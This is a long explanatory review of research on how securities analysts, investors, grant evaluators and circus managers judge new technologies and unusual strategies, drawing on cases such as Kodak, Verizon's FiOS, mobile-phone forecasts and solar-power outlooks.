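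At first, analysts judged the telephone companies by "income" measures, such as free cash flow, and pressed them to reverse any investment that made those measures worse. Qwest went along. In August 2007 Credit Suisse reported that Qwest's chief executive, Richard Notebaert, saw no need to build a television network like Verizon's and would urge his successor to take the same view, which would preserve Qwest's strong cash flow.

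Analysts also kept counting access lines, a measure made for the copper network. Suppose a household replaces a $40 telephone line with a $100 package of calls, television and internet over fibre from the same company. Revenue from that household rises by $60, but analysts who count copper lines record a loss. The company therefore looks worse on the old measure as it moves more customers to fibre.

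In the second stage, the companies' results got worse on the traditional measures, and managers began to explain their investments in terms of growth. The traditional measures now showed the old business's problems but not the new one's successes. Benner and Beunza write that analysts became more willing to adopt new measures once FiOS brought in revenue that no one could have predicted from the existing measures.

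In the third stage, analysts began to favour investments they had opposed and became less supportive of the cash-saving strategies they had backed. They even applied the growth standard to a company that wasn't pursuing growth. A manager could now be in trouble for having followed the analysts' earlier advice. As a check, Benner and Ranganathan counted words in the reports and calls and found a shift towards the language of growth.

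The change took years. In January 2006 Morgan Stanley was still asking Verizon to pull back. In February 2008 Deutsche Bank recommended buying Qwest's shares even though the company had decided to spend $200 million on fibre. That was about four years after analysts had reacted badly to similar spending by Verizon and nearly six years after Vonage's launch. Not all managers adopted the new language. In July 2009 Qwest's managers were still telling analysts that quarterly free cash flow had risen from $460 million to $657 million, mostly because they had invested less.

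Deutsche Bank said it made its recommendation because many investors who cared only about a possible dividend had sold their shares, which gave Qwest's new managers more freedom to invest for the long term. *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies* finds the same pattern in the shareholding data. Growth investors moved into the telephone companies, income investors moved into the cable companies, and the gap between the companies' ratings narrowed. So the analysts may have learned something about fibre, or they may have adapted their reports because their readers had changed. Probably both happened, and the two are hard to separate because better results from fibre would also have attracted the new shareholders.

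### Right about the company, wrong about the technology

The 1994 Prudential report predicted "meager (and distant)" returns from electronic imaging. That sounds badly wrong about digital photography, but it was a fairly good forecast for Kodak, which filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

A columnist made the opposite mistake ten years later. In September 2004, *A Kodak moment* (Hellweg, 2004) reported that one of the six firms covering Kodak rated it a "buy" and the others rated it "hold" or lower. "They are wrong," Hellweg wrote. He cited encouraging facts about the technology: only about 30% of American households owned a digital camera, Kodak was the second-largest seller in the country, and it had sold 80% more cameras in the second quarter than a year earlier. The analysts were more worried about Kodak's gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for production, which was shrinking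 from about 60% to about 20%.

Kodak predicted that its digital sales would grow by 36% a year between 2003 and 2007, which would turn every $100 of digital sales into about $342. If the gross margin was roughly 60% on film and 20% on digital products, the additional $242 would bring in about $48 of gross profit, enough to replace the profit on only about $81 of lost film sales. Kodak's gross profit could therefore fall even if its digital sales more than tripled, provided film sales fell fast enough.

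People disagree about whether better managers could have saved Kodak. The University of Maryland (2012) blamed a rigid bureaucracy and middle managers who couldn't stop thinking in terms of film. According to a more sympathetic account in a University of Rochester magazine, Kodak had seen the change coming, but electronic imaging was less profitable and made no use of the company's chemistry or factories. Kodak had also diversified into copiers and pharmaceuticals, and it later disposed of businesses it had acquired or built in the process. This gave investors some reason to doubt its next new venture.

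The telephone analysts may also have been partly right. A decade after Verizon started building FiOS, the telecoms analyst Craig Moffett said that it had not come close to earning more than its cost of capital, the return that investors require. If he was right, shareholders would have been better off without FiOS, even though it gave customers a better network. But Moffett is a securities analyst himself, and he judged FiOS by the kind of measure that is in dispute.

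Benner has a good answer to the defence that analysts kept quiet about digital photography simply because they doubted that Kodak could profit from it. They were recommending Kodak because of its film business, and she found that their optimism about its film-based products "was not generally associated with successful outcomes". An analyst who believed that film was dying and that Kodak would make little from digital cameras should have told clients to sell. Raising the rating to "buy" because film was doing well makes sense only if film's success was going to last, or if the analyst was looking no further than the next year or so.

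That last possibility would partly excuse the analysts, because a share can do well for a year even if the business behind it will be gone in fifteen. To find out whether the upgrades were good advice, one would have to compare Kodak's share price with the rest of the market in the months after each upgrade. Benner's answer is about the products' longer-run success. On that question the analysts of the 1990s did badly, but her answer doesn't count against the more sceptical analysts of 2004.

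Kodak's failure is also an imperfect test of the analysts' views, because analysts can help bring about what they predict. Benner and Ranganathan found that threatened companies tended to cut investment after their ratings worsened. If Kodak's managers held back on digital products to please the market, pressure from analysts may partly explain its poor results.

### Two industries in which the new technology won

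Benner studied digital photography and internet telephony after both had proved to be serious threats, which is selection on the outcome. The studies include no failed technologies for comparison, so they can't show how often analysts are wrong when they dismiss something new.

This problem affects some findings more than others. Analysts wrote more about hybrids than about digital cameras and reacted differently to cable and telephone companies, and both findings would hold whichever technology had won. But the judgement that these preferences were mistakes depends on the choice of cases. Analysts were too hopeful about products that would have kept film in use, and the attention they gave to Photo CD and APS shows that they weren't hostile to new products in general.

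The 814 photography reports also represent far fewer independent judgements, because they cover only two companies. In *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, Benner calls the research "a first step" and offers two possible explanations for her findings. Analysts may stick with familiar approaches until the new technology affects profits, or their valuation models may have no good way of handling it. The evidence from telephone companies gives some support to both, since analysts changed their measures only after the old ones had begun to give poor results.

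Benner told the Star Tribune that the finding applies to publicly traded companies whose investors have come to expect predictable earnings and cash flow, and that growth companies and private companies have more leeway.

Benner and Beunza describe a related case that involved neither film nor copper wire. Mary Tripsas studied a company, which she called Linco, that moved from digital photography into flash memory. The analysts who already covered Linco kept treating it as a digital photography company, although digital photography was by then the old category.

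## Stock-market data on unusual companies and strategies

Benner's analyst reports come from two industries in which the new technology won. Studies of share prices can cover thousands of companies, most of which faced no technological upheaval, so the fate of one technology can't determine the result. But share prices don't show investors' reasons, so a researcher who finds that one kind of company sells for less than another still has to work out why.

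### Companies whose analysts don't match their industries

Zuckerman tested his theory of the illegitimacy discount on American companies from 1985 to 1994. He needed to know how badly each company's analysts matched its businesses and how far its share price fell below the expected price.

To measure the mismatch, he compared the industries in which a company operated with the industries its analysts followed. If a company makes 60% of its sales in chemicals and 40% in drugs, and only chemicals analysts cover it, then, roughly speaking, 40% of the company lacks the right specialists. The mismatch is greatest when no relevant specialists follow the company.

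Researchers usually measure this kind of discount by comparing a company's market value with what its parts would be worth at the typical valuations for their industries. Suppose a company has annual sales of $600 million from chemicals and $400 million from drugs. If companies that make only chemicals are worth 1 times their annual sales and companies that make only drugs are worth 3 times theirs, the two businesses should be worth $600 million and $1.2 billion, or $1.8 billion together. If the stock market values the whole company at $1.5 billion, the discount is about 17%.

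Zuckerman found that companies traded at a discount when the analysts who followed their industries didn't cover them. *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) Categorical Imperative*, by Brent Goldfarb and Liyue Yan, could not reproduce two of his three sets of results. Zuckerman shared data with them, which helped them trace the discrepancy to a coding error in his study and to differences between data sets on analysts. Those differences are a problem for anyone who studies this question, because the mismatch score depends entirely on which analysts cover which companies, and the databases apparently don't agree on that closely enough.

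Testing the theory also requires choices that the theory doesn't settle, such as which companies to leave out. Goldfarb and Yan repeated the analysis under a broad set of plausible assumptions and charted how the results varied, using what they call epistemic maps. They also tested a later period. The results were not robust, and they concluded there was too little evidence to advise managers to seek out specialist analysts.

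The illegitimacy discount may still exist. An effect that appears only under some assumptions could be absent, or it could be small and hard to measure with crude data. But Zuckerman's study, which made the discount famous, now gives little reason to believe in it. Many later papers, including Benner's on incumbents, cite its result as established, and they need evidence of their own.

There is better evidence that having any analysts at all matters to a company's share price. Analysts may drop a company because they expect it to do badly, so Kelly and Ljungqvist's *The Value of Research* looked at companies that lost coverage for unrelated reasons, such as a brokerage closing its research department. When news came out that a company had lost all its analysts, its share price fell by about 1.1% on average, or $8.4 million in market value. The more analysts a company still had, the less its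 price fell. The 1.1% drop is fairly modest, and it reflects the loss of all coverage rather than coverage by the wrong analysts.

The discount in the invented example could also be an illusion. If the company's drugs business is weaker than its competitors and is worth only 2.25 times its sales, the parts are worth $1.5 billion and the market has priced the company correctly. The same is true if the drugs business is good but investors have bid up the shares of pure drug companies from 2.25 to 3 times sales.

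In *The Two Faces of Analyst Coverage*, Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis (2005) found that companies with unusually heavy coverage tended to be overvalued and to earn low returns later, and they blamed investment banks and analysts for promoting the shares. Overpriced competitors could therefore explain part of a discount, but only part, because companies with little coverage did trade below their fundamental value. Charles Lee and Eric So came close to the opposite conclusion in *Uncovering Expected Returns*. They found that analysts give extra coverage to underpriced shares, and that the companies analysts favour do better afterwards. Given this disagreement, researchers can't safely use heavily covered shares as the standard for judging other companies' shares.

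### Unusual strategies sell at a premium

Litov, Moreton and Zenger looked for a penalty on unusual strategies, which they attribute to the cost of analysing them. *Strategy* (Zenger, 2013), an article for managers, describes their method. They examined all 7,630 companies that traded publicly in the United States between 1985 and 2007, and compared how each company's sales were spread across the standard industry codes with the average for its industry. If the average company in an industry makes 80% of its sales in chemicals and 20% in plastics, a company with the same split isn't unusual, and one that makes half its sales in drugs is very unusual. They measured complexity separately, by counting the industry codes in which a company reported sales.

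Fewer analysts followed unusual and complex companies, after allowing for factors such as size and trading volume. The analysts who did follow them tended to follow fewer companies in total. This is consistent with these companies taking longer to analyse, but it would also happen if they mostly attracted analysts who had less work to begin with.

*Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox* reports evidence that unusual strategies raise a company's value, and that the shortage of analysts covering such companies takes some of that value away. Zenger says that the first effect is larger on average. Suppose an unusual company would be worth 15% more than an ordinary one if both had the same number of analysts, but its thinner coverage reduces that premium to 10%. The uniqueness discount that people cite the study for is the missing five percentage points, which nobody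 can see directly in the share price.

Some accounts of the study claim more than this. Washington University in St. Louis, where Zenger then worked, announced that "the market actually tends to undervalue companies with complex or unique strategies". Zenger called the conclusion that markets routinely undervalue them "inescapable". He cited Zuckerman's discount in support, eight years before Goldfarb and Yan failed to reproduce most of it. But that conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. To know that the 5% is missing, we would need to know what the company would be worth with more analysts, and the obvious way to estimate that is from similar companies that have them. If analysts choose the companies with the best prospects, those companies would have been worth more even without the extra coverage.

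The measure also misses much of what makes a technology discontinuous, because it is based on sales and a new technology usually has hardly any. Kodak's spending on electronic imaging in the early 1990s would barely have affected the measure until customers started buying the products, however far the company was moving from film. So this study is mainly about companies with an unusual mix of existing businesses.

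Researchers who measure unusualness in other ways have also found that unusual companies do better on average. Hoberg and Phillips (2014), in *Product Market Uniqueness, Organizational Form and Stock Market Valuations*, identified comparable companies by the vocabulary associated with their products. Companies with more distinctive products had higher valuations than their peers, whether they were conglomerates or had a single business. *The technological uniqueness paradox* compares patents instead, which comes closer to the kind of change that Kodak faced. Companies whose patented technology differed more from their competitors' performed better on average, but they were harder for analysts to understand, and investors demanded a higher return for holding their shares.

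Private investors seem to like unusual companies too. *Measuring founding strategy* compared the websites of new startups with those of the five most similar public companies. The more a startup's website differed from theirs, the more early financing it tended to get. More distinctive startups also did better for their shareholders, but the advantage appeared only after the fifth year.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors value companies less simply for being unfamiliar. However, the premium doesn't prove that an average company would gain by becoming more unusual. A company that is already doing well can more easily try odd things, and a company whose odd strategy fails quickly may never reach the stock market or may soon leave it.

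### Bad ratings and lower investment

Benner and Ranganathan studied established companies facing a new technology, so their work bears more directly on discontinuous change. They found that threatened companies in photography, fixed-line telephony and newspapers tended to cut capital spending after analysts' ratings worsened. How strongly this shows that analysts caused the cuts depends on the study's statistical method, fixed effects.

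Suppose a large company always spends about $900 million a year and always has a rating of 2 ("buy"), while a small one always spends $100 million and always has a rating of 4 ("underperform"). Their spending differs because of their size, but someone comparing them might think that bad ratings cause low spending. A fixed-effects analysis avoids this mistake by comparing each company only with its own average. These two companies would not count as evidence because their ratings never changed, and only a company whose rating changed can show whether its spending changed afterwards.

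Benner and Ranganathan also controlled for events that affected all companies in a given year and for each company's spending the year before, since companies with big building programmes rarely stop suddenly. Once the previous year's spending is included, subtracting each company's average distorts the estimate, because the random variation in that spending is also part of the average. They therefore used the Arellano-Bond method, which works with year-to-year changes and uses older figures to predict them.

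The link between ratings and later spending was statistically strong. But fixed effects control only for company traits that don't change over time. A newspaper's prospects were worse in 2006 than in 2000, and both its managers and its analysts could see that. The controls for revenue, earnings and share price capture some of this decline, but not what people expected to happen next.

Benner and Ranganathan treat the technological upheaval as a natural experiment, an outside shock that changed analysts' ratings. This isolates the analysts' influence only if the shock affected spending solely through the ratings. But the internet also gave newspapers a good reason to buy fewer printing presses, whatever analysts thought of the companies.

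The same example shows why capital spending can be a poor measure of how a company responds to new technology. A newspaper that stops buying presses and hires web developers may be adapting well, but its capital spending will probably fall. The measure makes more sense for the telephone companies, because new networks cost a lot to build.

The buybacks that companies announced when they kept spending despite poor ratings also have more than one possible explanation. Benner and Ranganathan think the managers were placating shareholders, and they cite earlier work by Edward Zajac and James Westphal showing that announcing a buyback lifts the share price even if the company never buys the shares. That suggests buybacks can be partly for show. But managers who believe in their investments will also think bad ratings have left the shares underpriced, which is an ordinary reason to buy them back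 and would produce the same data.

### Cable companies, telephone companies and their shareholders

*Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies*, by Benner and Ranganathan, compares analysts' reactions to cable and telephone companies as both began selling the same package of services, so their strategies were roughly the same. Analysts preferred the cable companies. Benner and Ranganathan attributed this to what each company's shareholders wanted, and tested that explanation on quarterly data for five telephone and four cable companies from early 2001 to mid-2008.

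They scored each mutual fund by its investment style, from 1 for mixed funds that held mostly bonds to 5 for funds that sought growth. "Value" funds, which prefer steady income, scored 3. They then averaged the scores for each company, giving more weight to funds that held more of its shares. If growth funds own 60% of the shares that mutual funds hold in a company and value funds own the other 40%, the company scores 4.2.

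At the start, the cable companies scored 0.77 points higher than the telephone companies. A one-point higher score was associated with ratings about one standard deviation better. Analysts also reacted more favourably to increased capital spending when a company's shareholders were keener on growth. These results held when Benner and Ranganathan compared each company only with itself over time, and when they controlled for its size, profits, debts and patents.

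They considered and rejected the possibility that cable companies simply had better prospects. They argue that analysts should, if anything, have preferred the telephone companies, which had more patents in the relevant fields, more customers to sell to, and well-known brands.

This isn't very convincing, because patents don't make fibre any cheaper to lay. The two groups also stood to gain different amounts from the same product. A cable company that sells internet calls to a household for $25 a month gains $25. A telephone company that moves its own customer from a $40 copper line to the same service loses $15. It may be right to do so, since it could otherwise lose the whole $40, but its shareholders have less reason to welcome the product.

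Like analysts, investors reacted differently to the two kinds of company, even though they had money at stake. Benner and Ranganathan looked at share prices after 17 telephone-company and 18 cable-company announcements about the new services. Over the following week, the telephone companies' shares did 2.25% worse on average than the general movement of the market would predict, and the cable companies' did 2.09% better. The researchers point out that studies of this kind usually find movements of around 0.5%. Either investors were also judging by category, or investors and analysts both saw a real difference between the businesses.

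Benner and Ranganathan reply that the early pessimism proved wrong, because analysts later saw promise in the telephone companies' packages and Verizon became a serious threat to Comcast. But a service can seriously threaten competitors without making much money, which was Moffett's complaint about Verizon's fibre network.

Having only nine companies also limits what any statistical adjustment can do. Each company has up to thirty quarters of data, but its shareholders and ratings don't change much from one quarter to the next, so the data contain far fewer independent observations than the number of quarters suggests. Benner and Ranganathan repeated their tests with a correction for this, but that correction works best with many companies and can be unreliable with so few.

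Comparing each company with itself also can't establish that growth funds caused the improvement in ratings that followed their purchases. Growth funds buy companies whose prospects they think are improving, and analysts raise ratings for the same reason. Benner and Ranganathan predicted each rating from the previous quarter's shareholders, which rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but funds may just act a quarter sooner than analysts.

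The two groups' shareholders and ratings grew more alike over time, but some of this may be regression to the mean. Any group picked for an extreme starting value tends to look more ordinary later, even if nobody has learned anything. The reports and earnings calls are better evidence that analysts changed their minds, because they show analysts changing the reasons they gave.

Another well-known claim about a shift in analysts' attitudes has failed a retest. According to FORRT's *The impact of corporate social responsibility on investment recommendations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, King and Saraf (2025) re-examined a 2015 study of how analysts treated companies with high social-responsibility ratings. They found no evidence that analysts' attitudes towards those ratings had shifted over time.

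### Working back from a price to a belief

Even a perfectly measured discount wouldn't reveal what investors believe about a company. In the simplest textbook formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect. If the dividend will be $10, investors require 9% and they expect growth of 4%, the share is worth $10 ÷ 0.05, or $200.

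| What investors think | Required return | Expected growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary company | 9% | 4% | $200 |
| They expect less growth | 9% | 3% | $167 |
| They see more risk | 10% | 4% | $167 |

Investors who expect a new strategy to fail to deliver growth and investors who only find it risky would pay the same $167. If dividends then grew by 4%, only the first group would have been wrong about the company. The higher cost of capital for companies with unusual patents may reflect this kind of risk, in which case investors could be judging the technology's average prospects correctly.

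Later returns don't easily settle the matter. If dividends grow by 4% a year and the share price keeps pace, someone who buys at $167 earns a 6% dividend plus 4% growth, or 10% a year, in both cases. A researcher could call that 10% proof that investors were too gloomy, or a fair reward for taking a risk. Choosing between these explanations requires an independent measure of the risk, and finance researchers have argued for decades about how to measure it.

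Analysts' written earnings forecasts are more useful here than share prices, because a company will beat the forecast of an analyst who underestimates it, but not that of one who only thinks its shares are risky. Analysts' recommendations are less useful because they also depend on the share price. An analyst can expect a new technology to do very well and still rate the shares "hold" because they already cost too much.

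The average effect of a strategy may not predict its effect on any one company. *Unique Strategies and Average Treatment Effects* (Snyder, Wuebker and Zenger, 2026) uses the example of an extra year of education, which raises wages by about 10% on average but might raise some people's by 25% and lower others' by 5%. A government can rely on the average because it makes policy for millions of people. A company usually gets only one attempt at a strategy, and the more unusual the strategy is, the less relevant the average company's experience becomes.

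The same applies to anyone judging the company from outside. A fund that owns hundreds of unusual companies can use the fact that they sell at a premium on average, but that average would have been little help to an analyst in 1995 trying to decide whether Kodak's digital cameras would ever make money.

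## Experiments on how experts judge new ideas

We can't tell from share prices whether investors marked a company down for being unusual or for being worse than its rivals. Experiments can help separate these explanations, because experimenters can choose who judges an idea and sometimes influence the judges' state of mind.

### Scientists scoring grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for short proposals for research on endocrine diseases (disorders of the hormone system) and received 150, each by a single author. The 142 evaluators were researchers at the school who averaged about 100 publications, and roughly two-thirds of them had never published on these diseases. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of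 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. The 12 highest-scoring proposals won $2,500 each and became the basis for a second round with $1 million in grants.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so the experiment shows how an evaluator's own expertise affected the score. A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's papers. Evaluators whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about 0.9 points higher than those whose work was closest. Specialists were harsher even though they benefit when their field gets money. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists could see more flaws. For example, a non-specialist can see that a cure would be valuable but may not notice that the proposed method won't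 work.

By contrast, Danielle Li found that proposals to the National Institutes of Health were more likely to win funding if they cited members of the review committee. But Boudreau and colleagues point out that those reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals with one another.

The choice of evaluators affected the rankings considerably. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores alone moved them by an average of about 32 places out of 150. Two random rankings would differ by an average of about 50 places. Some of the 32-place shift is noise, because a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable.

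Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustments for factors such as the topic and the author's publications. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

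This result is less certain than the one about expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Novelty and scores were almost uncorrelated before the adjustments, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on what the researchers adjusted for. They also had the necessary details only for proposals from inside the school. There were at most 72 of these, a small number for separating the effect of novelty from the effects of topic, author and presentation.

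If specialisation makes people resist new approaches, the specialists should have penalised novelty more than the outsiders. Boudreau and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but their estimate was so imprecise that they could have missed quite a large one.

### When a low score is a mistake

Evaluators show a novelty penalty when they score novel ideas lower than less novel ones. They can do this without making an error, because the penalty compares the scores of the two groups with each other, not with how the ideas turned out.

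Suppose evaluators give conventional proposals an average score of 7, which turns out to be exactly right, and give novel proposals an average of 5. The penalty is two points whatever happens next, but the evaluators may have been too harsh, correct or too generous:

| Average score of novel proposals | What they turn out to deserve | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 point too low |
| 5 | 5 | None |
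| 5 | 4 | 1 point too high |

Boudreau and colleagues could not tell which row their evaluators were in, because they never observed the proposals' true quality. They accept that novel research may have worse prospects on average. An earlier version of their paper had a bolder title, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012).

They do argue that the low scores weren't just accurate. The results of novel research should vary more than those of conventional research, so accurate scores for novel proposals should vary more too, and these didn't. The argument isn't very strong, because evaluators who can't tell which novel proposals will succeed would give them all similar scores, and those scores could still be right on average.

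Even accurate scores can lead to bad funding decisions if the funder cares about more than the average. For example, ten conventional projects might each produce 5 units of benefit, while nine of ten novel projects produce 1 unit each and the tenth produces 30. The novel projects average only 3.9 units each, so an evaluator is correct to score them lower. But a funder who can expand the best project and drop the rest should probably choose the novel group.

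### Circus acts and their audiences

To find out whether evaluators are wrong about novel ideas, researchers need to know how the ideas turned out. Justin Berg of Stanford met this requirement by studying circus acts. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), he asked 339 circus professionals to predict how audiences would respond to new acts. They were 177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*. The study also included 150 people with no connection to the circus.

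Each participant watched ten videos and predicted what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg compared the predictions with the reactions of 13,248 members of the public, who each watched one randomly chosen video. They rated how much they enjoyed it, and they could share it or give part of a small cash bonus to the performers.

Circus creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than circus managers did, but they overrated their own acts and had no such advantage in judging them. People who did both jobs fell in between. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, managers were no more accurate than people from outside the circus, and on one measure they were worse.

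Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that managers tended to undervalue novel acts. Some of these acts did badly, but others were among the most successful in the study. The managers' low forecasts look like errors here, because audiences liked the novel acts more than the managers expected.

The size of the creators' advantage is less clear. Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers* describes the creators as about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often people would share a video. That could mean either that their errors were half as large or that their forecasts correlated twice as strongly with the results.

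Berg's explanation is that creators spend time on divergent thinking (searching for new combinations that might work), while managers go straight to comparing an idea with what has worked before. Most of the managers had once been creators, so if he is right, the job may have changed how they judged. But people who go into management may have been different from the start.

Berg therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which he randomly assigned some participants to come up with ideas for new products and others to write down criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four products that consumers had already tested. The participants who had come up with ideas were more likely to put the best product first.

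The best product in this test was also highly novel, so anyone who had only become keener on novelty through the exercise would have done well, even if their judgement hadn't improved. To distinguish the two effects, the test would also need sets of products in which the novel idea was a poor one.

Being a creator does not guarantee good judgement either. INSEAD Knowledge reports that creators with strong track records were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because they were overconfident. Berg's own summary makes the narrower claim that creators lost some of their advantage over managers when their own ideas were poor but succeeded with audiences anyway.

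The managers are the closest match to securities analysts because they mostly judge other people's ideas. Their poor results contrast with the finding that analysts who once worked in an industry forecast its earnings slightly better than other analysts do. But those analysts were predicting profits, usually of businesses with a track record, rather than how people would receive something new. Circus audiences also make up their minds within minutes, whereas the market for digital cameras took many years to develop.

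### Uncertainty and a running shoe

Uncertainty may put people off new ideas even if they say they like creativity. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, first tested this on 73 people with an average age of about 23. To make 28 of them feel uncertain, the experimenters told them they might win extra money in a lottery. The other 45 heard nothing about a lottery.

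Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words on a computer. In one part, people press one key for creative words, such as "novel", and unpleasant words, such as "vomit", and another key for practical and pleasant words. In the other part, creative words share a key with pleasant ones. If people are faster in the first part, researchers infer that they associate bad things more with creativity than with practicality.

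The people waiting for the lottery leaned slightly towards practicality, with a score of 0.15 on a scale where zero means no preference. The others leaned towards creativity by 0.23. When the experimenters asked directly, the two groups gave similar answers.

In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. Students who had argued for one solution gave it 5.06 out of 7 on average, and the others gave it 5.76. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small intervention.

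The hidden bias explains little of this difference. When Mueller and colleagues adjusted for each student's score on the implicit test, the estimated effect of the essay fell only from 0.64 to 0.56 points. The students also rated just one product, so the essay may have made them stricter about everything, not just creative ideas.

Both groups rated the shoe well above the middle of the scale, so the students did not reject it. They also judged how creative it was, not whether it would sell. A person can find a product unoriginal and still expect it to sell well, so the ratings are not forecasts that could turn out wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest that organisations may discourage creative ideas by asking their gatekeepers to pick the single best one, but neither experiment involved professional gatekeepers.

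### Searching by industry

The way people search may also affect what they think of unusual companies. In *Categorical Engagement and the Contingent Nature of Typicality Effects*, Tyulyupo and Kovács (2026) studied this with 567 people in a university laboratory. Each participant described a business idea, such as a wine shop that also offered tastings, and then searched a database of more than 500,000 companies for its likely competitors. They could filter by industry, keyword, location and number of employees.

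Tyulyupo and Kovács had a language model, GPT-4o, rate from 1 to 100 how typical each company was of the most common industry on the page of results. For example, Harvard Medical School scored 95.7 for education, while Icon Collective, which trains musicians, scored 21.2. In a separate check, the model's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.72).

Participants who filtered by industry and didn't enter a keyword tended to choose typical companies. By the study's estimates, a company that was 50 points more typical had about 65% higher odds of being chosen. Participants chose only about 3% of the companies that appeared, so that is roughly a 5% chance instead of a 3% chance. In the other searches, typicality made no clear difference.

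Tyulyupo and Kovács think that searching by industry changes what people compare a company with. Someone who filters for education companies is likely to judge each result as an example of an education company, and by that standard a university rates higher than a music academy, whereas someone who types "interactive learning" is more likely to check whether the company offers that. Their results support this explanation, because typicality mattered only for the industry that dominated the search results. Many companies also belonged to a second industry, but how typical they were of it had no effect once the researchers accounted for the first.

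If this is right, a company's oddness puts it at a disadvantage only when the evaluator starts from a category. This may help explain why studies of the penalty disagree. Tyulyupo and Kovács cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Jungsoo Ahn, Jean-Philippe Vergne and Amanda Sharkey, who reviewed 25 years of research on spanning several categories and found no effect that held in every context.

How well the industry category matches the business idea also matters. For one participant's wine shop, "winery" was a much better match than "service industry". Typical companies had less of an advantage when the match was good, and Tyulyupo and Kovács say the advantage disappears when the match is good enough. Their estimates imply that this happens only near the top of the range they observed. An extra 50 points of typicality more than doubled a company's odds of selection when the match was one standard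 deviation worse than average, and still raised them by about 37% when it was one standard deviation better than average.

Participants chose how to search, so the search method may not have caused the difference. A person who already has a clear picture of the competition might both type a keyword and ignore typicality. The study compares each participant's searches with one another, but this only partly solves the problem, because people may get a clearer picture as they search. There was also no correct list of competitors, and a typical company may really have been the more dangerous competitor.

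Securities analysts usually have less choice of category than these participants, because their employers assign them to an industry. Tyulyupo and Kovács didn't test assigned categories, but they think the effect could be weaker or disappear, because people may not adopt a category as their own way of seeing things if someone else chose it.

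## Old technology forecasts compared with what happened

Berg could check the circus managers' predictions almost at once. Researchers checking technology forecasts have to find old ones, and the famous ones were badly wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

### Mobile phones

In the early 1980s, a consultant reportedly told AT&T that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many.

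The evidence for this famous story is thin. It was in print by August 1993, when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw Cellular, the country's largest wireless company. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* reported that a consultant's study with the 900,000 figure had "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down mobile phones. The article didn't name the consultant. Sheldon Hochheiser, a historian at the engineering society IEEE, identifies the consultant as McKinsey in IEEE-USA InSight and dates the study to 1983. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and adds that McKinsey considered the technology not worth pursuing. None of the three quotes the study or gives its title, and the later two may be repeating older accounts.

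The lesson depends on the study's date. AT&T's mobile licences went to the regional telephone companies when the company broke up on 1 January 1984. A study from 1980 could easily have influenced that decision, but one from 1983 had much less time to do so.

The number is believable, because others in the industry made similar forecasts. In early 1984 a marketing director at Telephone and Data Systems predicted more than 2 million subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless. Leinster (1984), writing in Fortune, expected nearly a million by 1990 even under a cost assumption he called unlikely. The country passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987.

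Forecasters didn't learn much from the surprise. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that in 1993 people in the industry joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were also far too low. Analysts then expected 25 million subscribers by 1997, but by early 1999 there were more than 60 million.

In 1983 a car phone cost $2,500 and a portable one $4,000, not including calls. A million customers may have been a sensible forecast for those phones. The forecasters probably went wrong by assuming that the phones on sale in 2000 would be similar.

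### Solar power and energy costs

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, has underestimated solar power for much longer. In *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), pv magazine complained that the agency seemed to consider exponential growth impossible, even though solar power had recently been growing that way. A review of the agency's annual outlooks since 1993, described in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even the most optimistic scenarios were far too low.

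Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. If installations grow by 25% a year, a flat projection will be too low by a factor of three after five years, and a new flat projection made the next year from a higher starting point will repeat the mistake. The errors are a bias because they all go in the same direction, but they aren't independent mistakes because the reports share a method.

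The International Energy Agency (IEA) told DW that its outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. That is a fair defence of any one scenario, since governments may later do more for solar power than they had promised. But the agency also publishes short-term forecasts, to which this defence doesn't apply. In 2021 it raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by about 25% only months after the previous one, and Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* notes that it had been raising its expectations repeatedly for a decade. Even then it expected the world to add only 145 gigawatts of solar capacity that year, after about 135 in 2020. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) pointed out that other forecasters expected significantly more.

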